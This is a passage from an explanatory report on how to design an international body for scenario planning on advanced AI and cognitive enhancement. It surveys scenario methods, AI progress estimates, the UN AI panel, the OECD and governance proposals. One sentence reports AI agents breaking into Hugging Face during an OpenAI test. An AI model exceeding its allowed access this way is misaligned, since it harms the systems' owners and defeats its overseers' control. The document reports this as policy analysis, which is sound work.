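# Designing an international body for scenario planning on advanced AI and cognitive enhancement

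## What scenario planning is and why an international body might do it

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write a few contrasting accounts of how the world might develop, work out what each would mean for them, and look for plans that would work in several of them. Armed forces, oil companies and climate scientists have used the method for decades, and the British government has applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Several writers and organisations now propose an international body that would maintain a set of these scenarios and help governments agree which futures to seek and which to avoid.

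The body would study transformative intelligence, meaning AI or enhanced human minds capable enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The comparison comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined transformative AI by reference to the agricultural and industrial revolutions (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND). Cognitive enhancement means raising human mental ability by drugs, brain implants, genetic selection or editing, or other technical means. Transformative AI and cognitive enhancement would both force governments to ask who gets the new ability, how fast it spreads and who controls it. However, the public scenario sets described below deal with AI, so a body that covered both would have much less to build on for enhancement.

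### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, which planners write to prepare for that future. A forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is or when it will happen. The IPCC (2023), the UN body that assesses climate research, makes the same distinction, describing scenarios as based on a coherent set of assumptions about driving forces and as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

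Suppose a labour ministry must set its retraining budget for the next five years, and a forecaster puts the chance that AI will do most office work as well as people by 2030 at 30 percent. That is too high to ignore but too low to build a budget on. The officials could instead write two scenarios. In the plateau, AI stays near its present level, employers keep spreading the tools they already have, and clerks need courses in using them. In the surge, AI overtakes people at nearly all mental work within three years, clerical jobs disappear faster than colleges can run courses, and income support matters more than training. The officials then test the draft budget against both scenarios. Long courses do well in the plateau but waste money in the surge. Short courses do tolerably in both if a rule moves money to income support once clerical vacancies fall below a set level, so the officials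 can choose them without deciding which scenario to expect.

The ministry is invented, but the range of outcomes is real. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) judged that AI might stall at roughly the level of late 2025 or broadly surpass human abilities by 2030. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace, and the paper gives no probabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz applied the ministry's test to plans for controlling AI. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than a surge in 2027 would leave, and equally bad if it has no fallback for a later surge.

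A ministry would sensibly spend far more on the surge if its chance were 50 percent than if it were 1 percent, so planners who leave probabilities out of their scenarios must still judge the likelihood eventually. Sarma and colleagues therefore want planners to use forecasts as inputs to scenarios. They also point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

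*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a much-cited guide, sorts studies of the future by whether the user asks what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. It counts answers to the first question as scenarios because many practitioners do, but "forecast" is a better word for them. An exploratory scenario starts from the present and asks what could happen, as the ministry did. A normative scenario starts from a wanted or unwanted future and asks how people could reach or avoid it. For example, a planner might start from a 2040 in which no single company or state controls the strongest AI, and work back to the agreements that countries would have to sign by 2030. Exploratory scenarios alone don't show which future governments should prefer, so a body that hoped to broker agreement on that would need both kinds.

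### From nuclear war to oil to government

Scenario planning began with the American defence analyst Herman Kahn. In the late 1940s, at RAND, he started telling short stories about the ways hostile countries might use nuclear weapons, according to *strategy+business* magazine. By 1967 he was running an exercise at the Hudson Institute in which large companies imagined the world up to the year 2000. Two planners from the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part. The exercise produced a "standard" world of free trade and steady growth, and an opposite world of tension, protectionism and state control. *Harvard Business Review* (2013) dates Shell's first oil-price scenarios to mid-1971. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports Wack's complaint that forecasts tend to fail exactly when a company needs them most, at the big shifts that make its whole strategy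 obsolete. Wack later said that the 1972 scenarios had let Shell foresee the oil-price rise of 1973–74. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, treats such claims as part of a myth that grew up around the method.

Shell gave its first set of scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat it saw in OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. The technique spread among companies, the OECD and national planning commissions, and climate researchers adopted it too. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL has a statutory duty to publish regular outlook studies, according to its *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019). Britain wrote its first scenarios for AI in 2023 and replaced them in June 2026 with the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures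 ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off".

### The pace of AI at the end of 2026

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For software work, it rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to figures that the Government Office for Science takes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

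AI also speeds up AI development. METR spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more modest picture of its own company. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on two- to four-hour research tasks doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, while people remained central to the work.

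Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI progress. On 14 January 2026 a METR researcher guessed that the software time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the researcher raised the guess to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The researcher also warned that the strongest models had nearly exhausted METR's set of software tasks, so it may be hard to check either guess when the year ends. Experts disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked whether AI would, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

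Forecasters can also guess too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared popular projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the tasks AI managed in real work were much shorter than the projections implied, and that the gap was widening.

A government that builds long-lived plans on one guess can be poorly prepared even when its general worry is right, as the UK's experience with pandemics shows. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, a characteristic of COVID-19. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

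### The case for one shared effort

Governments and their advisers already have several sets of AI scenarios, but the sets do not match. The British scenarios vary six major uncertainties, from AI's capability to global cooperation. The OECD's four scenarios vary only the speed of technical progress. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, a study for the G7 countries, considers both speed and who leads in its four scenarios: flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI, and artificial general intelligence. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. If one finance ministry tests its plans against "US-led AI" and another against "Slow Burn", neither can easily tell whether they have prepared for the same thing or whether their plans would clash.

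The duplication also takes a lot of work. Over 70 experts contributed to Britain's first set of scenarios, and three years later officials rewrote the whole evidence base for the second. A small country that wanted its own set would have to repeat much of this or borrow one that someone else wrote around different interests.

The British Government Office for Science intends its scenarios as a shared baseline, so that departments plan against the same futures. An international body would give states a shared baseline too. The nearest precedent is in climate research, where common scenarios were a main link between the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and cutting emissions. In the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University similarly argues that a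 single method of assessing risk lets governments compare regions and, if they keep it from year to year, see whether policy is working. She adds that a global assessment on its own may overlook local conditions.

The benefit of a common set of scenarios depends on how hard it is to translate between separate sets, and there is a little evidence that translation is possible. Mengesha and colleagues checked their own library of AI crises against the five British futures and found that every crisis fitted at least two of them. But that was one small team comparing one pair of sets. Doing the same for dozens of countries, each revising its scenarios on its own timetable, would be ongoing work that some body would still have to do.

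### The case against

The most obvious objection to an international body is that it would be slow. In the IPCC's last assessment, the working groups used different scenarios because of time lags in the research they drew on, as the IPCC (2023) acknowledged in slides for a side event at the UN climate talks. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the evidence for governments, needed two interim updates in the autumn of 2025 because AI was changing too fast for its yearly schedule. Britain had no foreign partners to negotiate with, yet it did not publish its 2023 scenarios until April 2025 and replaced them fourteen months later. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions.

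When British officials revised their scenarios, they kept nearly all of the original critical uncertainties, the open questions whose answers distinguish one future from another. They split one in two, moved part of another, and otherwise changed only names. The framework stayed largely the same through three years of very fast progress, although the evidence behind it became outdated. This suggests a partial answer for a shared body, which could perhaps agree on the framework slowly if it could update the evidence quickly.

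A second worry is that an international body will lean towards consensus. According to Fournier-Tombs, the UN's new scientific panel on AI hopes to reach global technical consensus, which she regards as a precondition for any global commitment on AI. Sarma and colleagues value structured disagreement more, because officials need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. Scenarios can in principle show disagreement well, since each rival view can have its own. But if every member state had to approve the set, members would be most likely to remove scenarios that embarrass one of them, such as one in which a government uses AI to keep itself in power.

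Capture is harder to guard against, because the choice of scenarios can introduce bias even if nobody writes anything false. Of the 15 planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used, 12 concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that this skewed the resulting list of what the country should be able to do. *Ghost in a Shell* argues that Shell deliberately used scenarios as tools of influence, to project an oil future free of natural limits and to win over managers, governments and the public. AI companies would have similar reasons to shape an international set of scenarios, and they hold much of the best information about their own systems. If all governments planned from one set, they would share the same blind spots, whereas separate national efforts, though also prone to bias, probably have different ones.

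### The nearest existing bodies, and a founder's choices

Three existing efforts come closest to the proposal. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which member states created in August 2025, is mandated to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impacts each year from existing research. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures has described desirable and undesirable futures and explored how to reach the former and avoid the latter, according to a 2024 OECD meeting summary. The International AI Safety Report reviews AI's capabilities and risks, and its 2026 edition drew on the OECD's scenarios. None combines a standing set of scenarios on both AI and cognitive enhancement with the task of helping governments choose among futures.

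Anyone founding a body to do so would face these choices, roughly in this order:

1. what the body may do, and what it must leave to others;
2. which organisation hosts it, and who sits on it;
3. how to win the support of governments, companies and other powerful people;
4. how to build the scenarios;
5. how to learn from experts and the public which futures they want;
6. which agreed criteria, if any, should separate good futures from bad;
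7. how governments will use the scenarios, and when the body should revise them.

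## Setting the mandate

Before looking for a host or members, a founder has to decide which technologies the body will cover, what powers it will have, and how far ahead it will look. These choices affect one another. For example, a body that only writes scenarios can easily add a technology to its list, but one that can stop research needs an exact definition of what it may stop, and every government will consider how that definition affects its own laboratories. The proposals so far range from a small team that would publish neglected scenarios to a council of nations that would direct the world's research on AI and the human brain.

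### Faggella's council of nations

The most ambitious proposal comes from Daniel Faggella, founder of the market-research firm Emerj, who set it out in two Emerj essays, *The International Governance of AI* and *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*. (The SDGs are the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.) Neither essay is dated, but the first mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in July 2019, so he wrote it after that. Emerj's ordering of the series suggests that the SDGs essay came second. Faggella has kept to the idea, citing the governance essay in *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination*, an episode of The Trajectory, a podcast he started in 2024. He has also sat on the OECD's AI futures group since 2019, according to his Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*.

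Faggella starts from four hypotheses. Much of humanity will become cognitively enhanced within 20 to 40 years. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is reasonably likely this century. No species stays unchanged forever, so humanity will either die out or turn into something else. People are amoral, so they will fight whenever fighting serves their aims. He therefore thinks the two major questions are what a beneficial transition beyond humanity would be and how people can get there without destroying themselves.

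He argues that the UN's existing goals don't help with either question, because they mostly concern relieving suffering, which people easily agree on. They give no guidance on choosing between, say, a world where AI runs the economy while people devote themselves to art and friendship, and one where governments ban brain enhancement and hold AI back so that ordinary humans remain the most capable minds. He also imagines some countries banning enhancement while others promote it, which would give an enhanced minority enormous power over everyone else.

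His first goal is therefore for the world's nations to sort scenarios into "probably beneficial" and "probably detrimental" ones. He expects them to identify clusters of futures to move towards or away from, and to reconsider these as things change, rather than agree on an ideal end state. In the governance essay he calls this a living "map" and gives an order of work for such normative scenario planning. Nations would first agree on distant goals and values, then sort scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years, then for the next 20 to 60. Finally, they would work out which policies and international norms would lead to the preferred near-term scenarios, and what part individuals, companies and states should play.

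Faggella's second goal is global transparency and steering. A council of nations would decide which kinds of brain enhancement to explore and which to hold back for now, and would monitor companies and countries for compliance. He concedes that nobody could inspect the code on every computer, so monitors would have to watch proxies, meaning outward signs of certain kinds of research, though he does not pick any.

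He thinks that agreement on preferable futures is "probably impossible", that technology moves faster than any bureaucracy, and that united governance may require a war. He argues for trying anyway because he thinks conflict is inevitable if each country follows its own policy on AI and enhancement.

That last step is weaker for enhancement than for AI. Countries have kept very different laws on embryo research for decades without fighting over them. The danger is easier to see with AI, because one country's lead could quickly threaten another's security.

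A second problem is that Faggella wants nations to ask what would be a beneficial transition beyond humanity, which assumes that there should be one. He lists a future in which humans stay in charge, but his premises imply that it would only be a delay, since he holds that people can slow this kind of evolution but not stop it. Many governments and religious groups would reject the assumption that a transition should happen, and a body with it in its founding text would lose them at the start. The sorting exercise doesn't need that assumption, so the mandate could direct the body to ask which futures people want and count "no transition" among the answers.

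### Proposals to inform the public and governments

A much smaller idea came out of a two-day event in San Francisco in February 2024. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, ran it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon*, Erkers (2024) reports that 61 participants, mentors and judges worked on institutions for transformative AI and produced nine prototypes.

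One of them, the Scenario Planning Institution, shared second place and won $5,000. It aims to make the public aware of the futures that transformative AI might create, especially those that companies, large nations and armed forces miss. The team planned to hire modelling experts, choose futures based on how neglected they were, their potential global impact and their relevance to the public, and publish the results in interactive form. It asked for no power over research, and would measure success by the number of overlooked scenarios it modelled, whether anyone used them, and whether they reached public debate.

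The reasons for wanting such an institution are more useful to a founder than its design, which is only a sketch. Participants complained that existing scenarios covered immediate issues or distant, theoretical ones but skipped the near future. They also noted that armed forces keep their scenario planning secret. That secrecy makes part of the mission hard to carry out, because outsiders can't know which futures the military has missed. A body that studied only overlooked futures also couldn't provide the shared baseline that would justify making it international, because ministries need to plan for the obvious futures too.

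Interest in scenario work was modest. Each participant had three votes to cast for goals for transformative AI. Global governance and cooperation received 40 votes, while "future visioning and scenario planning" received 14, tied for last of six categories with epistemics (improving what people know and agree on). Even these participants, who had given two days to designing institutions for AI, showed limited interest, so a founder probably can't expect governments to ask for scenarios unprompted.

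Another prototype, the Delphi Collaboration Protocol, limits a body's powers in a different way. Its team proposed a constantly updated platform of world models that many people would contribute to and that decision-makers could use to draw conclusions for their own situations. Because governments would not have to agree on a common verdict, the platform would be easier to join than Faggella's council, but it would not help them agree on which futures to seek.

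### The Millennium Project's sequence of steps

The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers with more than 70 branches, has done extensive preparatory work on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI). It first collected the views of 55 AGI leaders on 22 questions, then surveyed a wider panel on possible rules and institutions. Finally, five authors wrote scenarios running to 2035, ranging from failure to success. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that these scenarios were in peer review. They describe how attempts to govern AGI might turn out, so they complement scenarios about technical progress, such as the OECD's.

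A Delphi survey, in which experts can revise their answers after reading other people's, bears directly on the question of powers. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in late in 2023 and 229 answered at least one question. They rated five models of global governance. The most popular was a body of governments, companies and other groups working with specialised AI systems, which 51 percent rated high or very high for effectiveness. A UN agency for AGI that shared some functions with other UN bodies got 47 percent. A decentralised system that nobody owns, which is nearly the opposite idea, got 45 percent.

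The survey had few respondents, recruited through the project's own contacts, so its ranking of the five models means little. But even people interested enough to take part had no clear favourite.

Answers about particular powers differed more. When asked what the design of a UN agency should include, 70 percent of respondents gave nine or ten out of ten to a means of switching off an AGI that broke its operating rules. Only 38 percent gave that score to an independent system, modelled on the IPCC, for continually monitoring compliance, and only 29 percent to continuous auditing software inside every AGI. One respondent thought real-time monitoring might be possible in a totalitarian country but very difficult in a democracy. Respondents seem to have liked the idea of control more than the inspection it would require.

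Jerome Glenn, who leads the project, later chaired an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he called for a General Assembly session on four proposals:

1. a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warning;
2. an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy;
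3. a UN framework convention with shared objectives and flexible protocols;
4. a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

A founder can read the list as a sequence. A government could accept the observatory, which only watches and reports, and refuse everything after it. The observatory is also the part most like a scenario body, because it would collect evidence of which scenario the world is moving towards.

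### Advice or steering

Faggella names four benefits of coordination: countries would not repeat one another's experiments, everyone would know more about risks and opportunities, supporters and opponents of a given future would clash less, and nations would share one process for changing course. An advisory body could provide much of this. Governments can learn about risks from its reports and find out early that a neighbour plans to ban something they plan to subsidise. But the body could not divide experiments between laboratories or stop one that most countries consider dangerous. If the main worry is that one reckless project could harm everybody, an advisory body could not prevent that harm.

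Steering would require the most from those with the strongest reasons to refuse. Faggella expects the countries and companies that lead in AI to oppose international governance, except where a company sees rules coming and joins early to gain an advantage over its rivals. The first members of a steering body would therefore probably be countries that do little of the relevant research. Monitoring would also be intrusive. One of the Millennium Project's five models would put the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, and give every country in the treaty equal access. This model offers a clearer proxy than anything in Faggella's essays, but it would require the United States and China to hand over control of their most valuable machines.

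Some of the project's respondents doubted that enforcement would work even with a treaty, since the UN had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons or the laying of landmines. Most still wanted some global governance, with national governments doing the licensing and enforcement.

Steering powers would also damage the scenarios. If a scenario in the "probably detrimental" group could lead to a ban on some line of research, governments and companies would fight over its wording as they fight over draft laws. They would have less reason to distort a scenario that only informs. In climate policy, the IPCC assesses the evidence without prescribing policy, and governments negotiate under a separate UN convention. This separation lets governments accept a report without accepting an obligation, though it has not kept politics out of the IPCC.

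Advice is easy to ignore for the same reason. Two of the hackathon's other prototypes suggest ways to give it more weight without creating a regulator. The World Convention on Transformative AI would ask countries to promise in advance to attend a global conference once AI passed defined milestones. The Global Deliberation Coordinator, which would run worldwide discussions among representative groups of people, would ask companies and international organisations to commit to using its service before it was built. A scenario body could borrow from both. It could define the milestones and report when AI passed one, while governments decided what to do next. Governments would find it harder to ignore a warning if they had already promised to meet about it, although that promise would not commit them to agreeing on a response.

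Opinion since 2023 has also moved towards limited powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, observed that the search for a single institution to govern AI had faded within a year, because the problems were too varied and the politics too difficult for one body. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) went further in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, arguing that only networked, distributed cooperation can keep up with AI. Xue Lan, a Chinese public policy scholar who also served on Glenn's panel, expressed a similar view in *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory. He described governance as an adaptive network in which the UN sets frameworks among nations while companies, safety institutes and industry associations do much of the rest.

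These arguments against one body that does everything count heavily against Faggella's council but much less against a small advisory body. A network of regulators, safety institutes and industry groups arguably needs a common set of scenarios more than a single regulator would, because no central authority tells its members which future to plan for.

### Should one mandate cover AI and cognitive enhancement?

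Faggella's case for a joint mandate rests partly on timing that now looks unlikely. In the governance essay, he expected both super-powerful AI and human cognitive enhancement to become viable around 2040 to 2060. If they arrived together, governments would face them as one problem. But Hobbs and colleagues think AI could broadly surpass human abilities by 2030. Genetic enhancement would take longer because the children have to grow up. A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen for predicted intelligence would not start a career until the late 2040s. Drugs and brain implants could spread sooner, but they have to go through medical trials.

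Different people also control the two technologies. A handful of companies build the strongest AI systems, so a body could in principle keep up with the most advanced work by talking to a few dozen people. Enhancement would reach the public through drug makers, device firms, fertility clinics and doctors, and the final decision would often rest with a patient or a parent. The body would therefore need machine-learning researchers and security specialists for AI, and geneticists, neuroscientists and medical regulators for enhancement. Economists and ethicists would be useful for both.

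Cognitive enhancement also has more rules that fit it than advanced AI does. Medical regulators license drugs and implants, and the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention forbids its parties to alter the genes that people pass on to their descendants. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people. That same month, Glenn complained that none of the laws and UN resolutions on AI addressed AGI.

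The World Health Organization has already done work on genome editing that is close to that of a scenario body. It set up an expert committee after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. The committee's 2021 governance framework includes invented cases, among them a trial of gene editing for sickle cell disease and the use of editing to improve athletic ability. The committee used each case to examine which rules and institutions would deal with it, but did not consider how the wider world might develop. This method would suit cognitive enhancement well. For example, a scenario body could use it to examine what would happen if a clinic in one country sold embryo selection for intelligence to parents from another.

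Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and colleagues set up the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, an academic network, to widen the international discussion of editing beyond scientists. It has no regulatory powers and is unrelated to the publication that carried Fournier-Tombs's article. Neither the committee nor the observatory covers AI, and both deal with only one of several routes to enhancement.

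These points favour separate mandates, but there are two good reasons to keep them linked. First, AI could bring enhancement forward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. A separate enhancement body that planned for the usual pace of medical research would be unprepared. Second, people may want enhancement because of AI. The hackathon's participants treated AI futures and human augmentation as separate goals, with separate teams, yet the augmentation group thought someone should determine whether augmentation might be needed to align AI with human aims. If workers or soldiers came to believe they needed implants to keep up with machines, neither an AI body nor a medical one would understand the whole problem.

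The best compromise is probably a mandate that focuses on AI and covers enhancement where the two interact: AI speeding up enhancement research, people seeking enhancement to compete with AI, and countries gaining power from both. Questions about the safety of a particular implant or the ethics of treating disease would stay with the WHO, UNESCO and national regulators. The body would pay too little attention to futures in which enhancement transforms society without much help from AI, but that seems tolerable for the first few years because AI is moving much faster.

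### How far ahead to look

Existing proposals differ widely in how far ahead they look. The Millennium Project's scenarios stop at 2035, while Faggella wants nations to sort futures for the next 100 to 200 years before turning to nearer ones. His order makes some sense, because people can't tell whether a near-term step is good without some idea of where it leads. But it puts the hardest agreement first, so nations would be debating the long-term future of intelligent life while decisions that might shape it were made without them.

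A short span would miss the effects of some current choices, most clearly those about genetic enhancement, because they will only appear decades later. Dates also become a poor guide if AI greatly speeds up research, because events that planners had placed in a 100-year scenario could happen within 10 years. A mandate could address both problems by asking for two sets of scenarios. One would cover roughly the next ten years and let ministries test their budgets and laws. A smaller, undated set would describe the world after transformative AI or widespread enhancement had arrived, and would inform debate about which futures to seek.

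### Too broad or too narrow

The SECHI Institute, a hackathon project with a single team member, had a mandate too broad to fulfil. It aimed to build software that would help manage the whole Earth, covering geology, space weather and human systems. Its measures of success included dealing with all the major current global crises. Its staff could never have reported doing that, and funders would have been unable to tell slow progress from failure. A scenario body with Faggella's full remit would face a milder form of the same problem, since sorting every possible future of intelligence has no natural end. A first year that ended with a list of topics and no published scenarios would be an early sign of trouble.

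Narrow mandates fail less visibly, because the body can do everything it promised and still miss the main change. The UN texts that Glenn criticised are about AI, so governments could reasonably believe that they had dealt with the subject. The Millennium Project's own survey had a similar gap, because its questions about a UN agency concerned the licensing of non-military AGI systems, although an arms race would be most dangerous in military use. States may accept inspections only if military systems are excluded. An advisory body can still cover those systems, because its planners can write scenarios about military AI from public information.

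Definitions can narrow a mandate too. The Millennium Project's 2024 survey defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously at a human level or better. Its later summary described AI that matches or exceeds people in most cognitive domains, which a system could do without being able to edit its own code. If the mandate depended on such a threshold, members who wanted to delay could argue for years about whether any system had crossed it. The hackathon used a definition based on effects on society, like Karnofsky's. Regulators could hardly use that definition, because they can't know a system's future effects when they decide whether to license it. It works well for a scenario body, because the planners decide what happens in each scenario and can explore a major change without first agreeing on what kind of machine would cause it.

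## Choosing the host and the members

An advisory body needs no treaty or inspectors, so a founder could place it almost anywhere. The choice still matters because the host usually controls who picks the experts, who pays them, who can change their text and how soon they can publish. The five realistic options are the UN, the OECD, a report backed by a group of governments, an independent institute, and a coalition of a few powerful states.

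| Home | Who appoints members | Who pays | Who approves the text | Speed | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN (scientific panel on AI) | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | UN budget and voluntary donors | The 40 experts | Preliminary report four months after first meeting | Governments as editors; experts on military AI |
| OECD (Expert Group on AI Futures) | The OECD | Mostly member governments | 38 governments, by consensus, for official decisions | Yearly reports in other fields | China and most poorer countries |
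| Government-backed report (International AI Safety Report) | Governments nominate advisers; chair leads the writers | Britain runs the secretariat | The chair | Yearly, with interim updates | Most low-income countries |
| Independent institute | Its own board or members | Donors, often project by project | Its own scientists | Potentially very fast | Governments, unless they choose to listen |
| Coalition of powerful states | Its member states | Its member states | Its member states | Untested | Everyone else |

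### The United Nations

The UN already hosts a body close to what a founder would want, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out its rules. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent a government or employer. The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

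More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026, although the United States voted against the appointments. In March the members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

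Neither the UN nor any government approves the panel's findings. The secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates, is allowed to help with logistics and research but not to direct the science. This freedom probably helped the members work quickly. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after their first meeting, and plan a first comprehensive report for 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). In September they published a short brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents broke into the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

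The same freedom left the members without a rulebook. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves, for 40 people who meet mainly online, most of whom don't know how the UN works.

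Funding is also uncertain. The resolution offers support from the UN's existing resources and invites voluntary contributions, which donors must make publicly. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) lists lack of funding first among three challenges, ahead of US-China rivalry and the lack of any means of enforcement.

The panel's mandate is the bigger difficulty for a scenario body. It limits members to synthesising existing research, which a new set of scenarios would stretch, and it excludes military AI, which would rule out a scenario about an AI arms race. Member states could change these terms when they review the panel at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. A founder who wanted the UN as host would therefore do better to prepare a proposal for that review than to campaign for a new UN agency.

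### The OECD

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which had three co-chairs and more than 65 members by mid-2024, is the existing group whose work is closest to scenario planning. The OECD also has the strongest record of regular, technical reports on world affairs, such as its *Economic Outlook*.

For those reasons, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) gave the OECD their top mark for competence when they compared possible hosts for a yearly report on advanced AI in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They were less impressed by its independence, because its official decisions need consensus among 38 governments, mostly rich and friendly to the West. The paper came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

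The obvious gap in the OECD's membership is China. China is a "key partner", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, but partners don't take part in the OECD's decisions. The OECD also absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which had a somewhat wider membership but did not include China either. Pouget and colleagues point to the negotiations over a global tax treaty, where the OECD's limited membership hampered its attempt to speak for more than its own members. Scenarios in which Chinese companies lead would have little credibility in Beijing if nobody from China had helped to write them, and probably not much in Brasília or Jakarta.

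### A report backed by governments

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and gave the chair, Bengio, full editorial control. Independent writers from several regions and disciplines draft the report. The British AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, hosted the secretariat for the first editions. An advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN comments on drafts but can't veto them.

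Governments chose different sorts of people for that panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists France's national coordinator for AI and, for India, Balaraman Ravindran, a professor in Madras. The report can print an adviser's objection, and in 2024 it printed the Irish representative's complaint that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". It still came out on time, six months after the summit, whereas a single objection of that kind could have held up an IPCC summary for days.

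Pouget and colleagues list the drawbacks of this arrangement. Britain set the procedures alone. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The writers covered only general-purpose AI, and only its risks, which frustrates countries that mainly fear missing out on the benefits. They also relied on published sources and had no way to receive confidential data from companies.

The report has nonetheless outlasted its initial one-year mandate. A 2026 edition appeared in its third year, so the report now runs alongside the UN panel. Bengio leads both, and Ravindran is connected to both. This overlap makes it easy for the two groups to share evidence, but if Bengio has a blind spot, both of the world's main AI assessments may share it.

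### An independent institute

An independent institute would answer to its own board and could publish its work as soon as it was ready. The hackathon's Scenario Planning Institution would have been one. Pouget and colleagues considered the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, and rated it strong on independence and global reach. They were unsure about its competence, because it had only recently begun to do much work on AI and would need outside money, which it usually raises project by project. They also doubted that it could get as much out of AI companies as a government-backed body could.

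Their example of how such a body can work is the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, which the Council supports. Countries with an interest in the Antarctic fund it and send delegates to a meeting every two years, and scientists do the research without governments negotiating over the results. It advises the Antarctic Treaty countries well, but they have been negotiating over marine protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002. Governments can easily ignore good advice from an independent body if they have no stake in it.

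### A coalition of a few powerful states

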